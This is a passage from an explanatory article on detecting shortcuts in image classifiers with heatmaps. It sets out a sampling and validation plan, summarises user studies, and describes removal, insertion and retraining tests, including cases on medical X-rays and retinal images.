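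Whether a result stands out can depend on the alternative it is compared with. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used the internal values of BERT, a language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and did far better than guessing at every layer. The right alternative was copies of BERT with random weights. The same procedure did so well on these that no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. Similarly, a 40% share for the bright centre is much larger than 1/9 but ordinary compared with the other classes.

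A reviewer should therefore pick the alternative that matches the claim, as with the baselines for average maps. According to the paper, beating a random network is a low bar, and exploratory work is exempt from testing because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. Someone looking through heatmaps can note that the corner seems bright without a test, but the claim that the classifier "relies on the corner in this class" needs both a comparison with the right alternative and a test that changes the image.

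### A plan for drawing and checking the maps

The remedy suggested earlier for fixed checklists was to check a pattern on a second batch of unseen heatmaps. This also guards against mistaking a chance repeat for a real pattern. The numbers below are meant for a classifier with 20 classes.

1. List every image that the classifier assigned to the class, whether correctly or not. If several come from the same patient or the same series, keep one of them at random.

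2. Let a program draw two random sets, one of 60 images for exploring and one of 100 for checking. Nobody looks at the second set yet. Sixty maps give a 95% chance of including at least one with a shortcut that marks 5% of the class.

3. Draw extra errors for exploration, about 30 if there are enough, and count them separately. If 10% of the predictions are wrong, the first set will contain only about six errors.

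4. Look at the first set and the extra errors freely, then write down the pattern as a rule that someone else can apply, such as "the brightest of nine cells is the lower-left one". Write down the comparison and the threshold too.

5. Apply the rule to the second set, mixed with maps from other classes so that the raters are blind to the class. A program can do this if the rule is simple enough.

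An estimate for the whole class has to weight the separate rates for correct predictions and mistakes by how common each group is. In the earlier example, the tag appeared in 10% of the maps for correct predictions and 60% of those for mistakes, and mistakes made up a fifth of the pile. The overall share is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.20$. Pooling 60 correct predictions and 30 mistakes without weighting would give 27%.

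The threshold has to allow for the number of classes. Dividing the usual 5% false-positive rate by 20 classes gives 0.25% per class. If the lower-left cell leads in 5% of the maps of other classes, a class without any special pattern would reach 13 or more out of 100 with a probability of 0.15%, so 13 is a suitable threshold. The check will succeed 97% of the time if the true share for horses is 20%, but only 20% of the time if it is 10%, so a failed check is only weak evidence against a pattern of that size. Finding weaker patterns takes a larger second set.

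The share from the second set is the one to report, because the reviewer picked the pattern for being frequent in the first set, and some of that frequency was probably luck. Tversky and Kahneman described a study with 27 significant correlations and asked respondents how many would be significant again in a repetition with fewer people. The median answer was 18, while 8 to 10 would have been a generous estimate. The share of heatmaps that show a pattern will shrink in the second set for the same reason.

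The second set can be used only once. If the first rule fails and the reviewer finds a better one while reviewing the failures, the new rule needs a third set. When a class doesn't have enough images for this, the reviewer can instead record every comparison, including those that showed nothing, and correct for all of them. Zgraggen and colleagues found that this can give results similar to those from a separate validation set. It requires more discipline, because people often forget to write down the comparisons that showed nothing.

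## Whether heatmaps expose a shortcut the viewer was not told about

Sampling enough heatmaps at random doesn't help if the reviewer overlooks the shortcut. The main argument for inspecting heatmaps by eye is that nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand. Famous successes fit this argument, such as the discovery that a classifier relied on the source tag on horse pictures. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), heatmaps similarly suggested that one skin-lesion classifier was using the dark corners of the images.

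Discoveries like these prove that viewers can find a shortcut without being told about it, but not how often they do. Failures usually go unrecorded. We only know that Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the borders in the aeroplane images because a cluster analysis found them later. To measure a success rate, researchers have to plant a shortcut, so they know what it is. The dispute is about what heatmaps reveal without that knowledge, but in most controlled tests researchers share it with the participants or build it into the measure. For example, Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on their list of parts before showing that the watermark ranked high.

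### Models trained to depend on a tag, stripes or a blur

The most direct test is the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In the training data, they gave every picture of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays) a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

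To check that a network depended on the mark, they calculated its spurious score, which measures how often its predictions switched, as described earlier. They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as reliant and used those that scored below 0.1 for every mark and class as normal models.

The researchers then made heatmaps with four gradient-based methods and measured how similar pairs of maps looked. Two random images score close to 0 on their scale and identical ones score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

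- Known shortcut: the reliant model's map of a marked picture against an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.

- Unknown shortcut: the reliant model's map of an unmarked picture against the normal model's map of an unmarked picture. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would warn a viewer.

- False alarm: the normal model's map of a marked picture against the reliant model's map of a marked picture. A high value is bad, because the two models look alike.

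- False alarm against the ideal map: the normal model's map of a marked picture against the map that marks only the shortcut. A high value suggests that the method marks something the model ignores.

These are the averages for the hand X-rays. The last column repeats the known-shortcut comparison for the blurred background.

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm | False alarm against ideal map | Known blur |
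|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of a picture. All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but none came close to marking the blurred background.

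The false alarms are the most damaging result. Maps of tagged X-rays resembled the tag-only map even for networks that ignored the tag. Part of this similarity may come from the measure, since a tag-only map is almost entirely dark and so are many heatmaps. But that can't explain the results for dogs, where the plain gradient's maps scored slightly higher for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71).

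The unknown-shortcut results are harder to interpret. Guided Backprop produced nearly the same maps for both models, so a viewer would have had no warning. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so their maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut, which is reasonable because a reviewer rarely has a normal model for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant. However, the table doesn't show how similar the maps of two normal models are, so it is unclear how much of the difference the shortcut caused.

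This comparison also uses only pictures without the mark, like an engineer whose test images all come from a hospital that doesn't use the tag. A class review often includes marked pictures, and then the reviewer has to notice the tag and judge whether the heat on it is a false alarm.

### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. They assigned the participants at random to two groups and told only one of them about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that somebody has defined with example pictures, or a list of the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. A control condition showed predictions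 without explanations. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts gave the model that relied on one a median rating of 3 when they saw heatmaps and 4 when they saw only predictions. The heatmaps may have made them more cautious, but they didn't reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. Telling people about possible shortcuts didn't lower the median for heatmaps. Only TCAV users who had been told about possible shortcuts rejected the model, and TCAV can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of, because someone must supply the concept. Seeing influential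 training pictures didn't help people distinguish the models at all.

Differences of a single point call for caution, because informed participants who saw only predictions, without any explanation, still gave the reliant model a higher median than the normal one.

A median also hides the minority who may have found the shortcut. If one viewer in five noticed the tag, the median would hardly change, but the chance that at least one of five independent viewers noticed it would be 67% ($1-0.8^5$). For a team checking a medical classifier, one member noticing may be enough. The participants also weren't typical of such a team. Of the 200, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The paper doesn't report how many heatmaps each person saw, so we can't tell from its results whether seeing more would have helped.

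### Half-marked cats and a model that uses colour

Google PAIR's demonstration with cats and dogs shows that whether heatmaps expose a shortcut depends heavily on which pictures the viewer sees. It counts how many of the highest-valued 0.5% of pixels in each heatmap lie inside a rectangle around a watermark. When every cat picture used for training had the watermark, most of these pixels lay in the rectangle, although the heatmaps of unmarked pictures were less clear.

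When only half of the cat pictures had the watermark, maps of marked dogs that the model mistook for cats still pointed mostly to the watermark. Maps of unmarked cats that it mistook for dogs seldom highlighted the empty corner. Heatmaps have difficulty showing what is missing, but PAIR mentions that the model may also have failed to recognise some of these cats because it had learned too little about cats. In those cases, a dark corner would be correct.

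Computing the measure also requires the rectangle, so it can only confirm a suspicion. PAIR lets readers look for a shortcut without a prior suspicion, by showing them maps from three "mystery models" and asking which of them use one. One model relies on the animal's colour, yet its maps highlight the face and body, as a good classifier's would. These maps may be faithful, since the colour is on the animal, so looking at a hundred more of them wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

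### A study in which viewers did learn the shortcut

The best evidence on the other side comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, whose experiments had 1,150 participants in total. One of them repeated the idea of the husky and wolf experiment with a proper comparison group. The instructions asked people to work out how the classifier made its decisions, but didn't mention the background. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing heatmaps for those. They did this three times. Half of the pictures were ones the classifier got wrong, so somebody who simply named the right animal would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

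| Shown with the example pictures | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Map made without the classifier | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

With Grad-CAM, people learned much of the rule from only five maps. Maps made without the classifier, which marked conspicuous parts of each picture, didn't help, so the gain came from information about the classifier and not from colourful pictures alone.

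Several differences could explain why heatmaps worked here and not for Adebayo and colleagues. The background is larger than a tag, and half of the examples were errors, which are especially informative. Participants had also practised inferring a classifier's rule from heatmaps, and they were asked to find the rule, not to judge whether the model was fit for use. The heatmap method matters too, since SmoothGrad, the only one in the study of 200 people, helped less than Grad-CAM.

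Heatmaps also helped people predict how a network would sort two families of leaves, but not how another network would tell red foxes from kit foxes. Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps didn't help with the foxes because the regions that mattered looked much alike in both kinds, so knowing where to look did little to help people predict the network's answer.

### Other experiments with viewers

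In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or horse in 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar examples, including some the network had got wrong. Those who also saw LRP maps of the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest. Even with the maps, participants were wrong more often than right about pictures on which the network failed.

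The maps also changed what people talked about. Features that a heatmap could mark, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 55% of those mentioned by people who didn't. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues therefore suspect that heatmaps may distract viewers from properties such as brightness and contrast, which is a problem if the shortcut is one of those properties.

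Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (*Do explanations expose bias?*, 2025) also studied a bias that was not a mark in one place. They trained face-recognition models on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people each compared LRP maps from a fair model and a biased one in 32 trials. Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to guessing, when the frontal faces were dark-skinned, but chose the biased model 58.1% of the time when the frontal faces were light-skinned.

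Other studies measure whether heatmaps improve people's decisions rather than whether they expose a shortcut. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay users judged whether individual predictions were correct, with no planted shortcut to find. On ImageNet pictures, users were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM maps, 72.4% when they saw only the model's confidence, and 76.1% with three similar training pictures.

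One medical trial included systematically biased models. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations marked irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But each clinician saw only six AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), and someone diagnosing a patient may not check whether the same odd detail was highlighted in the previous case.

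The newest experiments with viewers often test something easier than finding a shortcut they weren't told about. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name the object in a picture from its heatmap and the part of the picture it left visible. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people tried to identify which of several objects a map was meant to explain. Good results on such tasks show that a map points to the named object, but a misleading map of a model that relies on a shortcut would do the same.

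None of these experiments was a class review. The table shows how little material the participants had:

| Study | People | Heatmaps per person | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64, half with maps | 12 per question, 14 questions | Predict the network's answer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 320, some with maps | 1 per question, 30 scored questions | Judge a single prediction |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | 242, most with maps | 15 | Learn the classifier's rule |
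| *MorphoSHAP* | 43 | 20 in the naming task | Name the object |
| *Disentangling Hallucinations* | 200 | 31 | Name the map's target |

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments with heatmaps and found benefits, null results and harm. In tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting its answers, the benefits usually came only from cases where the AI was wrong. This is another reason to include the classifier's errors in a class review.

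### Would a full class review do better?

Defenders of class reviews can reply that people in these experiments saw too few heatmaps. If a shortcut shows up in 5% of a class's heatmaps, a random sample of 15 will include no examples of it 46% of the time, but a sample of 60 will include none only 5% of the time. Heatmaps from other classes would also help a viewer see that a bright corner is unusual.

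Some studies support the idea that well-organised material helps. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers looked at visualisations of individual neurons and decided whether each one responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The question didn't name a shortcut, and the researchers classed a feature as spurious if most workers chose one of the last two answers. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), crowd workers described patterns in ImageNet classifiers in their own words, most often mentioning colour and shape. The maps of PAIR's mystery model had failed to reveal colour. But nobody knew the full list of shortcuts in either study, so nobody could count the ones people missed.

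*ASAP* (2026) tested a tool that groups AI-generated images so that people can search them for recurring patterns. Participants consistently found the obvious patterns, such as a rider on a horse, but differed on the finer ones. Several reviewers would therefore probably find more patterns than a single reviewer who worked for longer.

The reply is right about rare shortcuts, but small samples can't explain all the failures. Adebayo and colleagues put their marks on every training picture of a class, so even a few marked test pictures gave a reviewer a chance to see the pattern. Showing people more maps can also reduce the attention they give each one. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that people given too many examples tended to look at only a random few. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* also predicts that visual inspection will become impractical for large test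 sets.

Comparing classes can even make a false alarm more convincing. If only one class's images have a tag, the tag will be bright only in that class's maps, even if the network ignores it. How often this happens depends on the method. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, whose maps did differ between the two classifiers on the horse picture.

### An experiment that could decide the question

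A decisive experiment requires people to examine two networks on the same pictures, in which only one class has a particular mark. One network should rely on the mark, with a spurious score above 0.85, and the other should not, with a score below 0.1. Training the second network on extra pictures with the mark in every class should keep it from relying on the mark. Since the pictures are identical, any difference in what viewers report must come from the heatmaps.

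Each viewer would examine only one network, without any hint about the mark, and would get one of four sets of material:

- 15 heatmaps with their pictures

- 100 heatmaps with their pictures

- 100 heatmaps with their pictures, plus 100 from other classes

- 100 pictures without heatmaps

Viewers would write down what they think the network relies on. Judges who don't know which network or material each viewer had would decide whether the viewer identified the mark. This is better than asking viewers to rate whether the model should be used, because it separates people who found the mark from people who were only suspicious. About 42 viewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a mark on a fifth of the class's images and with a shortcut that has no specific location in the image, such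 as a colour cast. Alqaraawi and colleagues also recommend studies that last days or weeks, which would be closer to how a careful team works.

The false alarms matter as much as the successes. Suppose 60% of viewers name the mark when the network relies on it and 40% when it doesn't. If one network in five relies on such a mark, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.27$$

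Nearly three in four accusations would be wrong. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, 75% would be correct. If there were a large gap between the two networks with 100 maps but not with 15, that would confirm the defenders' reply. If viewers named the mark equally often for both networks, they would be reacting to the pictures and not to what the network does with them.

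## Testing a suspected region by changing the image

Someone who notices a mark while looking through a hundred heatmaps may suspect that the classifier relies on it, but the suspicion may be wrong. They can test it using the definition of reliance, by changing the mark, keeping the rest of the image the same, and seeing whether the output changes. One can remove the mark from images of the class or insert it into images of other classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures and also pasted it into a picture of a car. Testing a claim about a whole class requires repeating the experiment on many images and comparing the result with a baseline.

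### Removal and insertion effects

The removal effect of a region $R$ is the average fall in the class score when something else replaces the region:

$$E_{\text{rem}}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y^c(x_i) - y^c(x_i^{-R})\right]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are images that the classifier assigned to class $c$, and $x_i^{-R}$ is image $i$ without the original content of $R$. The insertion effect is the average rise in the score when that content goes into images of other classes, $z_1$ to $z_m$:

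$$E_{\text{ins}}(R) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[y^c(z_j^{+R}) - y^c(z_j)\right]$$

The spurious score is an insertion test too, but it counts switched predictions instead of points.

Any patch placed over a picture can change the score a little, so neither effect means much alone. We therefore make the same change to a control region of equal size in each image and subtract its effect. If the differences across $n$ images have standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval around their mean is about $\pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$.

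In an invented example, the average map for "horse" has 40% of its heat in the centre and 15% in the lower-left corner, and each region covers a ninth of the picture. A researcher runs each test on 100 images and finds a standard deviation of 2.5, so the intervals extend 0.5 to either side.

| Test | Effect | Effect of control region | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, removal | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
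| Centre, insertion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Corner, removal | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Corner, insertion | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |

Covering the centre causes a drop of 1.1 points, but covering a control region causes a drop of 1.0, so the result doesn't confirm that the classifier relies on the centre. The centre fails both tests despite being brighter in the heatmap than the corner, which passes both.

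The average can hide how the effect is spread over the class. A difference of 1.2 could mean that the score fell by 6 in twenty tagged images and didn't change in the other eighty. It helps to report how many predictions changed and to repeat the test on tagged images alone. The control also has to be fair. Covering a patch of empty sky removes almost nothing from the image, so almost any other region would look important by comparison. Many random patches are therefore a safer control than a single one.

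### Pasting the brightest tenth of an image

Bright regions can do badly in an insertion test. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) ran one on a ResNet-50 in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, using 50 randomly selected ImageNet classes. For each class, they took an image that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, made a Grad-CAM map and cut out the 10% of the image where the map was brightest. They then pasted this piece onto the test images of all other classes. Their measure, predictive power, is the share of those images that the network assigned to the piece's class, divided by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. A value of 1 means that the pasted piece works as well as a real image. The average over the 50 classes was "considerably low".

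They compared this with patterns found by a program that searched one image for the pixels that would most reliably make the network assign other images to the class. These patterns had an average predictive power of 0.32 when they covered 3% of the picture, 0.70 at 5% and 0.94 at 10%. Some values were above 1. For example, the network recognised only 26% of genuine chains, but the 10% pattern for "chain" made it classify about 69% of the other images as chains.

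Zhao and colleagues admit that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a Grad-CAM map is meant to explain one image and not a class. The search also optimised its patterns for this test. And a pasted piece has to outweigh the other picture's own object, most of which is still visible. The low result therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the bright region in its original picture. It does count against inferring, as class reviews often do, that a region makes the network predict the class because it was bright in one picture.

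An insertion test should use unaltered content from real images. When Zhao and colleagues let the search alter the image as well as choose pixels, most of the chosen pixels were in the four corners. They think the network had learned least about the corners and was easiest to fool there. So optimised pixels in a corner can change a prediction without resembling anything the network learned from its training images.

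### What to put in place of the region

The main objection to removal tests is that covering a region creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the region mattered. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to a ResNet-50. The network misclassified the animal whether they removed the most important squares, the least important or a random selection. Its wrong labels included "crossword puzzle" (which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles), "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

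The same thing happened across ImageNet. Blacking out half of each picture at random shifted the predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Removing a quarter of a picture was enough to make the predictions largely unrelated to what was still visible.

This can make a removal test useless for judging heatmaps. Jain and colleagues removed the squares that scored highest in four kinds of LIME explanation: the network's own, those of a network with the same design but a different random start, those of a network with another design, and random ones. Removing the squares changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast in all four cases. The fill colour also affected the explanations, because LIME covers parts of the picture to produce them. Explanations made with eight different colours agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did.

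A control region corrects for damage that any patch would do, but the choice of fill can still distort the result. For example, black squares may raise the score for "crossword puzzle" wherever they are. The simplest precaution is to repeat the test with several fills, such as grey, blur, noise and a piece of another photograph, and to trust only an effect that appears with all of them. Even then, the size of the effect can depend on the fill, as it did with the aeroplanes' borders.

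Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal because some of their patches can be left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing in this way. When they compared explanations using this method, removing the patches highlighted by the transformer's own explanations changed its predictions fastest, as it should. The method doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels.

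Realistic inpainting uses an image generator to fill the region with plausible content, such as grass in place of a watermark, which avoids strange-looking patches. But the generator may also change parts of the image outside the region, as it did in Hinns and Martens' pictures of rowing boats. To avoid this, one can copy only the pixels inside the region from the generated image into the original.

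### Retraining without the region

A more expensive answer is to make the strange images familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.

2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.

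3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, because training results vary a little.

4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after the removal of random pixels.

The random removals show how much retraining matters. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

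They also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. Removing the twelve useless features first should not reduce accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so a completely wrong ranking would have looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

On this benchmark, pixel rankings from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in the benchmark's scores, so a method's rank may depend partly on how blurry its maps are.

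To review a class, one would remove the same suspected region from every image. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) did something similar with recordings of brain activity. For each combination of participant group and emotion, it used one average relevance map to decide what to remove before retraining, and compared the results with random removal. This tests the average map rather than a collection of individual maps.

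Retraining, however, measures what information the data contain without the region. A reviewer usually wants to know what the original network does, which a removal test on that network measures. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose one deletes the lower-left corner from all pictures, retrains and finds that horses are as easy to recognise as before. The new network may have learned to use riders and hurdles because there was no tag, while the old one may still depend on the tag.

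### When removal changes nothing

A removal effect of zero is also compatible with reliance, if other parts of the picture carry the same information. Zech and colleagues' X-rays are an example, since most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital without the metal token. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one network adds 4 points to the horse score if it detects a rider or a hurdle, and no more if it detects both. Another network adds 4 points only if it detects both. The table shows the effects for a picture with a rider and a hurdle, and for pasting a rider into a picture with neither:

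| | Remove rider | Remove hurdle | Remove both | Insert rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With the first network, covering one region at a time suggests that neither the rider nor the hurdle matters, a mistake that insertion corrects. With the second, removal reveals the reliance but insertion does not. Both tests are therefore worth running, even when the first test gives a clear answer. One can also remove regions in pairs, but nine regions make 36 pairs, and testing them all brings back the problem of chance findings. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more of the picture and looking for a sudden drop, which would indicate that the last copy of the information has gone.

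Real networks can have many redundant cues. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident when everything else is masked. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, a standard network needed about 9% for 90% confidence. Four participants who saw only the selected 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

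These are the accuracies for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Test pictures | Trained on whole pictures | Trained on pictures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.1 | 51.3 |

The random-pixel control shows that the selected pixels are special. The last column suggests that they hold real regularities of the dataset, because new networks could learn from them and generalize to new pictures. But a network chose the pixels after seeing the whole picture, so their arrangement may carry information about the class that the pixels alone wouldn't.

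Carter and colleagues call this failure overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence where nothing is recognisable. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and for traffic lights they included sky. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

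That conclusion needs care, because pixels that are sufficient on their own may not decide the prediction when the whole picture is visible. Two search procedures found different sufficient sets for the same CIFAR-10 networks, and only one procedure favoured the edges. For one network, pixels were concentrated along the bottom border only because of how the procedure broke ties. Pixels selected with one network gave only 25.8% accuracy with another of the same design, trained from a different random start. If so many small sets are sufficient, covering any single region may change little, even when the network uses it.

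### From heatmaps to a test on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked at heatmaps and then tested what they saw. They trained networks in the same way as several published systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and more than 100,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut for telling positive X-rays from negative ones. On X-rays from a Spanish region, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

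The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters or tokens that show left and right, as well as arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. In the positive X-rays, they also marked the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the picture than in the negative X-rays. The researchers therefore hypothesized that the side markers and the height of the shoulders each affected the prediction.

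To test the first, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This is removal and insertion at once, and the fill is a real marker, so the result looks natural. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Change | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
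| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the p-values that DeGrave and colleagues report. A change of −5.63 divides the predicted odds by about 280, and +13.85 multiplies them by about a million. These effects are very large for a marker that contains no information about the lungs. The random patches are also a demanding control, since some of them probably fell on the lungs.

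These figures describe individual X-rays. Testing a thousand random patches shows that the marker is unusually influential in that pair, but not how large its effect is across the class. Estimating the class-wide effect would require swapping markers in a few hundred pairs and averaging the results.

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for cues by training an image generator to turn negative X-rays into ones that resembled the positive set, and vice versa. The generator changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions for these images. Because the generator made all the changes together, this method couldn't show which ones affected the predictions, but it produced a list of candidate cues without any heatmaps.

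Their study also shows why testing on new data can't replace changing the image. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data as well, so a network that used it would keep part of its accuracy there. Someone who looked only at accuracy would mistake this for medical knowledge.

Some differences between image sources are not confined to a region that can be covered or swapped. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests whether a single suspected property is enough to separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset. Sharpness and contrast were each enough in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. A positive result means that any network trained on the data could use the shortcut. Checking whether a particular network uses it requires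 testing that network, for example by blurring or sharpening its test images.

### Hypotheses about men's and women's eyes

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, explicitly used heatmaps as a source of ideas. They trained a network to identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists can't do. Its AUC was 0.73 on one test set and 0.66 on another. Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97 with hundreds of times as many images.

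The heatmaps marked the optic disc, the blood vessels and to some extent the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. They did so for both sexes, so location alone gave no hint of what differed. A second technique, which alters an image to raise the score for one sex, was more helpful. The "male" versions acquired thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From all this, Delavari and colleagues wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the vessels have more branches in men". They tested these on 100 photographs that had played no part in training, and tested nine of them again on 400 more. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations:

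| Feature | 100 images | 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
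| Vessel coverage, lower quarter near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank in the second set, most by more than two thirds. Without that set, the optic disc's area would have been one of the main discoveries. Two of the five confirmed differences passed narrowly, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048.

People could learn to use the confirmed differences. After about 15 minutes of training on them, 26 ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair 65.9% of the time, up from 51.6%. People with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much.

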